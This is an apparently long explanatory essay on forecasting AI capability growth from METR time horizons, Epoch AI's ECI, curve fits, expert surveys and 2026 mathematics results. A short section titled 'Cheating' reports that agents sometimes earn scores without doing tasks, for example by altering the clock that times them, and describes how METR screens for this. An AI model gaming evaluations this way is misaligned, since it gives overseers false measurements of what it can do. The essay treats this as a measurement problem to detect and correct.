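The choice of measure can matter a lot, as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 show. Their ECI scores were almost identical, at 149.9 and 150, but METR's revised horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 50% longer than GPT-5's. Some of that gap could be chance, since the intervals for both horizons are wide. But the ECI and METR also test different things. A model that is unusually good at long programming tasks can have a much longer horizon than other models and still be average across many benchmarks.

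The ECI can rise by the same number of points each year while the horizon multiplies by the same factor each year. If every ten-point rise in the ECI went with a fourfold increase in the horizon, the ECI would follow a straight line while the horizon curved steeply upwards. A reader might conclude that progress was steady from the ECI chart alone, or explosive from the horizon chart alone. A forecaster can compare the two by plotting the horizon on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same space.

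### Computing power is an input

Arguments about the pace of AI often cite computing power, which is an input to capabilities rather than a capability itself. More chips let a company train larger models, run more experiments and give each model longer to work on a problem, but the company can also use them just to serve more customers.

Better methods can produce a stronger model with the same chips, so counting chips can miss advances in capabilities. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, which the next section examines. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

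Suppose a company doubles its total computing power in a year and raises the share it spends on reinforcement learning from 5% to 20%. Its computing power for reinforcement learning grows eightfold. The company may be able to double its total again the next year, but it can raise the share at most fivefold more, to 100%. If its models improved quickly in the first year, a forecaster would need to know how much of the improvement came from raising the share before expecting equally fast improvement to continue.

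The amount of computation an agent can use also affects the measurements. METR limits how much text an agent can process during a run, and checks that the limit is high enough, because an agent with too small an allowance can fail a task it is able to do. With a very large allowance, it might succeed, but at a cost no employer would pay. A forecast of what AI will be able to do at a given cost therefore needs results from runs within that cost.

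### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set were eight hours or longer. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures among the longest tasks, a curve that crosses 50% at 10 hours fits almost as well as one that crosses at 40 hours.

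Small decisions about the analysis then start to matter. In early 2026, METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that METR needed much longer tasks, and the November update added some.

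METR's formula also has a problem with short tasks, because it assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found, using the results of 26 models, that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

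Much of the growth from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of an hour fell within this easy range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that one doubling can represent much more progress than another. Another easy range, or an unusually hard one, among tasks that take weeks or months would affect forecasts.

### Estimated human times

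METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated times across all tasks at 29%, so the estimates are concentrated in the long tasks used to judge the newest models.

If every task really took people half as long as METR thought, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. A mistake that affects only long tasks is more serious because it changes the doubling time. Suppose the best horizon appears to grow from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If people could really do the 16-hour tasks in 8 hours, the horizon doubled only three times, or once every 5.3 months.

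*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's calculations while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

METR's averages also leave out people who failed. If one person finishes a task in an hour and three others give up after five hours, METR counts it as a one-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

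METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled professionals, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. This possible bias is untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's score. A forecaster who needs to know whether AI can do a 20-hour task today should test it on tasks of that length rather than rely on a published horizon of 20 hours.

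### Cheating

An agent can sometimes get a high score without doing the task. An agent asked to speed up a program, for example, might change the clock that times it. METR uses keyword searches, language models and its own staff to look for suspicious runs. Several people review those runs and correct the scores where necessary.

If reviewers miss a model's cheating, its measured time horizon will be too long. This error could grow over time if better models find loopholes that earlier ones overlooked, and part of the measured progress would then be progress in cheating. In January 2026, METR removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. This helps, but it makes the new scores less comparable with the old ones.

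### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end. In most jobs, people have to find out what a colleague wants, fit the work into an existing project and satisfy someone who judges the result without a scoring program. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

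In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that there is now an enormous gap between the horizons METR's test would show and those for real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, he gives an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's test. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

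Naam's figure of 26.7 hours comes from a formula that converts ECI scores into time horizons, not from a measurement, so it could be wrong even if METR's method works perfectly. He also considers the objection that some requests inside the companies may be impossible. If a quarter of requests were impossible for anyone, an agent could never succeed more than 75% of the time, even on the shortest tasks. It would then have no 80% horizon, though it might still complete many jobs that take a person several days.

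The comparison is still a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as forecasts of what an agent will do in an office. But Cotra gives examples of AI agents completing projects far longer than their measured horizons at the time. They have built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), projects that would take a person weeks or months. Both had very clear specifications, which may explain why the agents succeeded. An agent may complete a month-long project with precise instructions but fail at a vague request that a colleague would handle in ten minutes.

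For a forecast about a particular job, it is therefore better to collect a sample of real requests, record how long experienced employees take to complete them, and have those employees judge the agent's work. Reporting success rates at several task lengths, as well as a time horizon, would show whether failures depend much on length.

### Models missing from the public data

METR's chart covers only publicly available models, and not all of them. When METR listed gaps in 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR publishes a score only when it has an estimate it is confident in.

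Companies also have better models that they have not released. METR sometimes tests these before release but publishes the results later. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 35% in that time. METR judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly.

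If the delay between building a model and releasing it stays the same, the chart is always out of date by the same amount, but its doubling time is right. If companies begin to hold back their best models for longer, the chart will show a slowdown that has not happened inside the laboratories. If they start releasing models sooner, the chart will show faster progress, but part of the speedup will come from the shorter delay.

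Outsiders can't easily correct for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Forecasts of what the public will be able to use can rely on the public chart, but a date for the first system to have a capability should be earlier than the chart gives.

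## Testing whether progress is speeding up or levelling off

The recent doubling time is useful for a forecast only if the trend continues. Progress could instead speed up or level off, and the same measurements often fit all three possibilities. A forecaster can rule some of them out by fitting a curve for each to the results of earlier models and checking how well it predicts the results of later ones.

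### Five curves on a logarithmic scale

In this invented example, the longest time horizon grows from one hour to four in the first year on all five curves:

| Curve | Shape on a logarithmic scale | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A straight line | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line that becomes twice as steep after a year | 4 hours | 64 hours | 1,024 hours |
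| Exponential | Each year brings 1.5 times as many doublings as the last | 4 hours | 32 hours | 724 hours |
| Hyperbolic | Rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite after four years | 4 hours | 64 hours | 262,144 hours |
| S-shaped | Flattens towards a ceiling of 20 hours | 4 hours | 11 hours | 17 hours |

The names can be confusing because they describe the shapes on the logarithmic scale. The straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially. On the curve labelled "exponential", the number of doublings grows exponentially, so the horizon grows even faster.

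Six months into the example, all five horizons are within 10% of two hours. METR's 95% confidence intervals for recent models run from about half to twice the estimate, so a forecaster could not distinguish these curves using measurements from the first year.

The S-shaped curve is a logistic curve, or sigmoid:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here h is the horizon, L is the ceiling and k sets the steepness. The date m is the inflection point, when the horizon reaches half the ceiling and is gaining the most hours per month. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is close to exponential growth, L × e^(−km) × e^(kt). We can estimate the product L × e^(−km) from early measurements, but not L and m separately, so a ceiling ten times higher with a later inflection point fits the data almost equally well.

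The slowdown is also gradual. The horizon's percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 − h/L, where h is the horizon and L is its ceiling, so the rate has fallen by only 10% when the horizon reaches a tenth of the ceiling.

Another argument is that the curve must eventually bend upwards. AGI could do a task of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and METR (2026) considers this a good reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth at some point. This might happen because, as Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an AI system that can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks lasting weeks should also manage tasks lasting months. A reader of the essay objected that junior programmers who can finish a task of several weeks can't automatically lead a project of several years. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show when the curve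 will bend or how sharply.

The choice of curve matters most for distant forecasts. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves to METR's results, including one that levels off, and found that all four fitted equally well. The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, while a curve that bends upwards reaches it between July 2028 and March 2032.

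### Epoch AI's test on later models

A flexible curve fits past data at least as well as any simpler curve that is a special case of it, even if the extra bends only follow noise. Out-of-sample testing deals with this by fitting each curve to the earlier data and measuring how far its predictions are from the later data.

In April 2026 Epoch AI used this method to find out whether AI progress had sped up. It tested eight curves on four measures of capability:

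| Measure | Content | First fit used models up to | Best forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Separate lines |
| Mathematics index | Several sets of mathematics problems | September 2024 | Separate lines |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code | January 2025 | One line for all models |

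For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from later models' scores. It then added the next model to the fit and repeated the test. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, as a compromise between testing a real forecast and having enough data.

In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first model, and the other letters are numbers that Epoch AI estimated from the data:

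| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one bend | A change of pace at any date |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A steady speed-up |
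| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A speed-up whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | A score that becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall for three of the four measures. Reasoning models scored higher from the start and improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

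The main findings held when Epoch AI changed which models it counted. One version used only major numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another drew lines between successive record-setting models, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI also repeated its rankings leaving out single models or blocks of time.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, possibly because it allows only five attempts and bans outside tools, unlike the work that companies have recently trained their models to do. The test could also have missed a change, because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

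Epoch AI warned against assuming that all capabilities had sped up. The three measures that showed faster progress consist largely of mathematics and programming, where companies have worked hardest and a computer can check the answers. The measures are also not fully independent, since the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks. Epoch AI also noted that "reasoning model" is a loose label. Companies began to use more reinforcement learning and to give models more computing power for each answer at about the same time, so the effects can't be separated using these data.

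The study compared a steady pace with a faster one and did not include an S-shaped curve. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown. The split describes the change that came with reasoning models well, but it can't predict the next change because it depends on hindsight. Nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models before OpenAI released the first major one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

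### False alarms

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, looked for a change of pace without dividing the models into types. They found that the pace changed in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units of capability a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, or about 8 and 16 points on the ECI's published scale. The later pace was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

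Reasoning models could have caused the bend even though it came five months before o1-preview. If the two fitted lines have to meet, a sudden jump followed by faster growth makes them meet before the jump. A jump of about three ECI points in September would be enough to move the bend back to April.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. When progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When progress stayed steady, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time under some conditions. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, and the method detects 90% of real doublings, a reported acceleration should raise that chance only to 37%.

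Missing a real change also makes forecasts less accurate. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend as it stood in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. For a forecast of a year or less, widening the range and waiting for more data may be enough.

### The case for a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's results fit a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. A single S-curve fitted to these models had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest gains in hours were already over.

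Their second model treats a time horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without being trained to reason, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. Each follows its own S-curve, and the two γ values set how much each contributes. The estimated inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

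Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several S-curves at regular intervals, each representing a technology, first grows exponentially, then more slowly as the technologies mature one by one, and finally levels off. In their account, larger models and more data drove the early growth in horizons, and reasoning kept horizons growing when that early growth faded. Their model has to level off because it includes only these two technologies. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and write that "unless significant breakthroughs happen, progress will plateau".

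The single S-curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average (root-mean-square error), compared with 14 minutes for the two-part curve and 18 for METR's exponential trend. This is weak evidence for a plateau, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the curves on the same AI models used to fit them, and both of their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's.

METR had also fitted its trend by minimising percentage errors, while Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve by minimising errors in minutes. A five-minute error is nearly 100% of GPT-4's original horizon but less than 4% of GPT-5's. Measuring errors in minutes therefore makes the shape of the curve depend largely on the newest few models.

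METR gives two reasons for not using S-curves. It has seen no sign of the exponential growth slowing, and with data from only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling. The second reason is stronger, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. The lack of a slowdown therefore shows only that any ceiling is still far off.

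### What later models showed

The single S-curve implies a ceiling that forecasters can check against later measurements. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. METR originally estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, the leading models just before and after that date. The ceiling should therefore be about 200 minutes, or less than three and a half hours.

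METR had already published a higher figure in December 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. That estimate alone could not rule out the ceiling, because its confidence interval started at 1 hour 50 minutes. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and, by May 2026, at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It had changed its tasks by then, but the change had lengthened GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, far too little to explain the increase.

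The two-part model held up for longer. Its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling until about 3 July 2026. At that pace, the 173-minute horizon that METR measured for GPT-5.1 Codex Max would grow to about six and a half hours by July. Reasoning would then have been near its inflection point, so further gains from it could at most roughly double the horizon, to about 13 hours, and better base models might add a little more. Mythos Preview had already passed that level in May. By November, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a week, and Newsroom America reported that METR's new results still showed exponential growth on some capabilities.

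The plateau that Ge and colleagues described has therefore not appeared in METR's measurements. Their forecast allowed for another breakthrough, so they could answer that one has come. No measurement can prove such a forecast wrong unless the forecaster says beforehand what would count as a breakthrough. Ge and colleagues had called their model a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, but the version of their paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

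*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the February forecast first in a list of failed predictions that a trend was about to level off. The list also includes official forecasts, repeated year after year, that solar power's growth would flatten, while it continued at the same rate. Every trend of this kind must end eventually, and a list of failures can't show how often such predictions succeed, but it does show that a fitted curve is a poor guide to when a trend will end. A forecaster who expects a plateau in the near future needs evidence of an actual limit, such as a shortage of chips, and an estimate of when it will take effect.

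### Why progress sped up in 2024

Three explanations of the 2024 speed-up lead to different forecasts. Reasoning models may have permanently raised the pace of progress. Companies may have made a one-off gain by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which had previously used very little computing power. Or the speed-up may be partly an artefact shared by the main benchmarks.

The first two are easy to confuse because even a temporary speed-up has a lasting effect. If progress doubles its pace for two years and then returns to the old pace, models stay two years ahead of the old trend. The two do lead to different forecasts, however. At the ECI's earlier pace of about 8 points a year, a capability 32 points away would take four years to arrive, but at 16 points a year it would take two.

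There is good evidence that reasoning contributed a lot to the speed-up. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that couldn't write out their reasoning (their chain of thought, or CoT). Across 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of only about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's horizons, measured on different tasks with reasoning allowed, have grown much faster.

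It is harder to tell whether the gain was a one-off. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated that METR's horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might push horizons to eight hours by then, but it had not produced a very large jump. The gradual speed-up makes a single burst of progress less likely, but it doesn't count against a boost lasting several years.

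If reinforcement learning gave only a temporary boost, progress should slow once companies can no longer expand it faster than their total computing power. There was no sign of a slowdown in late 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. If so, the boost from reinforcement learning could have faded without a visible slowdown, because AI's help with research made up for it.

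The same difficulty came up with a single model, Mythos Preview, which seemed to deliver six months of progress in two on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. In the spring of 2026, Todd thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run, and suggested checking whether the next one or two major releases were also ahead of the trend. In November, with more models available, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the data fitted a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR's assessment had already rejected the idea of a jump alone. Testing whether the pace has changed after one strong model requires data from the models that follow it.

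An apparent speed-up could be an artefact of a measure's scale or of the choice of tasks. On METR's scale, for example, horizons might have grown quickly just because models were crossing the easy range between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. That can't explain much of the speed-up, because Nguyen and Fithian got almost the same trend as METR when they estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures and rescaled the results.

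The choice of tasks is a more serious concern. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and METR's tests of judgement are too new to show a trend. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% time horizon for real work inside the company grew much more slowly than METR's chart suggests. That is only four months of data from one company, but it tracks growth in useful work rather than in test scores.

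So far, the evidence best supports a real speed-up on tasks with checkable answers, which reasoning models at least partly caused and which had not faded by late 2026. It doesn't show that progress on other work sped up by as much. The three explanations predict different results from here:

| Explanation of the 2024 speed-up | Tasks with checkable answers | New tests that companies haven't trained for |
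|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Fast progress continues after reinforcement learning stops taking a larger share of computing power | Faster progress here too, if the change is general |
| One-off gain | Progress returns to the older pace from a higher level, unless something new speeds it up | Any speed-up fades in the same way |
| Artefact of the benchmarks | Fast progress continues on familiar kinds of test | Little or no speed-up |

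Researchers can test the artefact explanation by giving old and new models a fresh set of secret tasks. To tell a lasting change from a one-off gain, researchers also need companies to reveal how much computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

### How long to wait

A forecaster can work out in advance when the data will be able to settle a disagreement. Take two forecasts of METR's horizons, one in which they keep doubling every 3.6 months and one in which they return to doubling every seven:

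| Time from now | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Ratio between the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times | 3.1 |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times | 5.4 |

The measured horizon of a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so testing one new model after six months would probably not show which forecast was better. Testing several models on the same tasks over a year probably would. If METR changes its tasks in the meantime, it would need to retest some of the older models.

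## Estimating whether a capability will arrive at all

Someone who calls rapid AI progress certain may mean that progress has been rapid, that it will stay rapid, or that it will reach a stated threshold, such as AGI. Measurements so far support the first claim, at least for tasks with checkable answers. The other two are forecasts, and each needs its own evidence.

Past growth doesn't establish that growth will continue. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, extended the recent growth of Anthropic's revenue and found that the revenue would equal the world's current output in early 2028, so it can't keep growing at that rate until then.

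A capability can arrive eventually even if progress is slow. One that is ten years away at today's pace would take forty years at a quarter of that pace, which is still well before 2100. Fast progress also doesn't guarantee that a particular capability will arrive. Models could improve at programming and mathematics for decades without becoming able to run a business, if those skills contribute little to running one.

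The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, accepts that today's language models are useful but denies that they will reach human level. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether they will.

### LEAP's two-step forecast

LEAP's pair of questions about AGI, from its survey of April and May 2026, shows how to combine "whether" with "when". According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying the conditional chance for each date by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

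| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. A headline saying experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century and puts the median seven years too early.

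By the same figures, if 2065 passes without AGI, the chance of getting it before 2100 falls from 80% to (80 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 50%.

These results are only approximate, because the product of two medians is generally not the median of the products. Three invented panellists show how large the difference can be:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
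|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Gus | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Hana | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, twice the true median of 20%. The problem matters most when panellists disagree, as LEAP's do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions. Combining each panellist's own answers before taking the median avoids the problem.

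The remaining 20% covers the chance that AGI arrives later or arrives without convincing most of the panel, as well as the chance that it never arrives.

### Why arrival might be nearly certain

AI progress has repeatedly got past obstacles that people thought would stop it. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 most people in the industry thought AI agents couldn't do significant jobs without a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. It was a stronger model, but Wiblin could see no progress on any of the supposed obstacles.

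Investment also gives researchers time to overcome the remaining obstacles. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending for 2026 at about $600 billion. Customers also pay well over what the models cost to run. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. Research funding is therefore less likely to vanish suddenly, but investors can still lose patience, and spending doesn't guarantee a discovery by a particular date.

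A third argument is that only one route to AGI has to succeed. If language models stall, researchers can try systems that learn from video, or the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. The human brain already does all the cognitive work in LEAP's definition of AGI, so a physical system can do it. This strongly supports the claim that AGI is possible, but it is weaker evidence that people will build it before 2100, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains.

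### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

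On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

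Few people expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be proved so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July, and 2035 just before the announcement. On 12 August, 100 days before the proof, Howlett correctly reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis.

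Howlett also reported that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem, which turned out to be the better predictor of what came next. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the night before the announcement asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson advised against being sure, because AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis with most of the same implications for number theory.

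The results refute the claim that AI can only repeat known mathematics. They are also hard to dismiss as a selection of problems that happened to suit AI, because people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI for three decades beforehand, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

How far the results apply to other work is in dispute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess. Marcus gives three reasons:

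- Alpöge guided the work over several months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone.
- The work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing for it. Medicine and business have nothing similar.
- A computer can check a proof, but it can't check most other work so decisively.

The first two reasons apply less well to an earlier result, from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. Wiblin notes that this was an ordinary language model with no special training for mathematics, and that it used no mathematical software. Alpöge also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus's third reason matters most for forecasts of AGI, and success in mathematics can't refute it. Yudkowsky agrees that the methods should carry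 over to whatever people can definitely test, but adds that this includes making AI better at making AI.

Wiblin said in July that a flash of insight, which companies don't directly train models to have, would be more persuasive than the unit distance result. Alpöge now describes tens of moments when Claude's ideas inspired awe, including an unexpected choice for the length of the proof's central chain of steps. This is one Anthropic employee's account, but it is close to the evidence Wiblin asked for.

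Most of the mistaken forecasts were about when AI would succeed rather than whether it could. The experts who gave a 60% chance by 2040 had not said that AI would never solve a Millennium problem. The results are therefore a reason to forecast earlier dates for work that computers can check. They should raise a forecaster's estimate of whether a capability will ever arrive only if the forecaster had doubted it for a reason that the proofs refute.

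Forecasters can also revise too far. After the Riemann proof, the probability implied by a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in a week. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

### Limits of today's architectures

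LeCun's case against language models rests partly on a comparison with children, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, sets out for Chinese readers. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At about three bytes each, that comes to somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with about two megabytes a second reaching the brain through the optic nerve:

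16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in as much data through sight alone as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what people learn about the physical world.

One reply is that bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what the child saw a moment before, while text condenses what other people have worked out. Children born blind grow up to reason as well as anyone else. Even if LeCun is right about text, companies can train models on images, video and the results of the models' own actions.

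LeCun wants to do much the same with a different design. Brown University (2026) reports that he considers language models essentially a dead end and that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. AMI Labs is building "world models", which predict what will happen after an action and can use those predictions to plan. LeCun has a financial interest in this approach, as the companies he criticises do in theirs.

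An argument against one route to AGI is evidence that AGI will arrive later, since researchers would have to change course. It lowers the chance that AGI ever arrives only if the other routes are also unlikely to work. LeCun expects one of them to work, so a forecaster who cites him as evidence that AGI will never come has misread his position.

In Seoul in October, LeCun said that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, but he conceded exceptions for mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Software is a large exception because companies use it to build the next AI systems.

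### Learning from experience

An AI system that couldn't get better at a job by doing it, as an employee does, might fail at any work its training didn't cover. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested three leading models on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. The models had the rulebook, could take notes and played up to 30 times. Only the last fifth of the games counted towards their scores.

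The models showed no improvement and stayed far below the 20 out of 21 that an expert human had scored. They also experimented less than a sensible learner would, although they had 24 games in which mistakes carried no penalty. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started at a higher level. When Epoch AI gave the models an expert's strategy guide, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

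Three months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. Epoch AI found that it was exploiting one overpowered card and banned the card. The result disproves any claim that AI can't master the game, but not the original finding about practice, because a model might work out such a card's value from the rules before playing.

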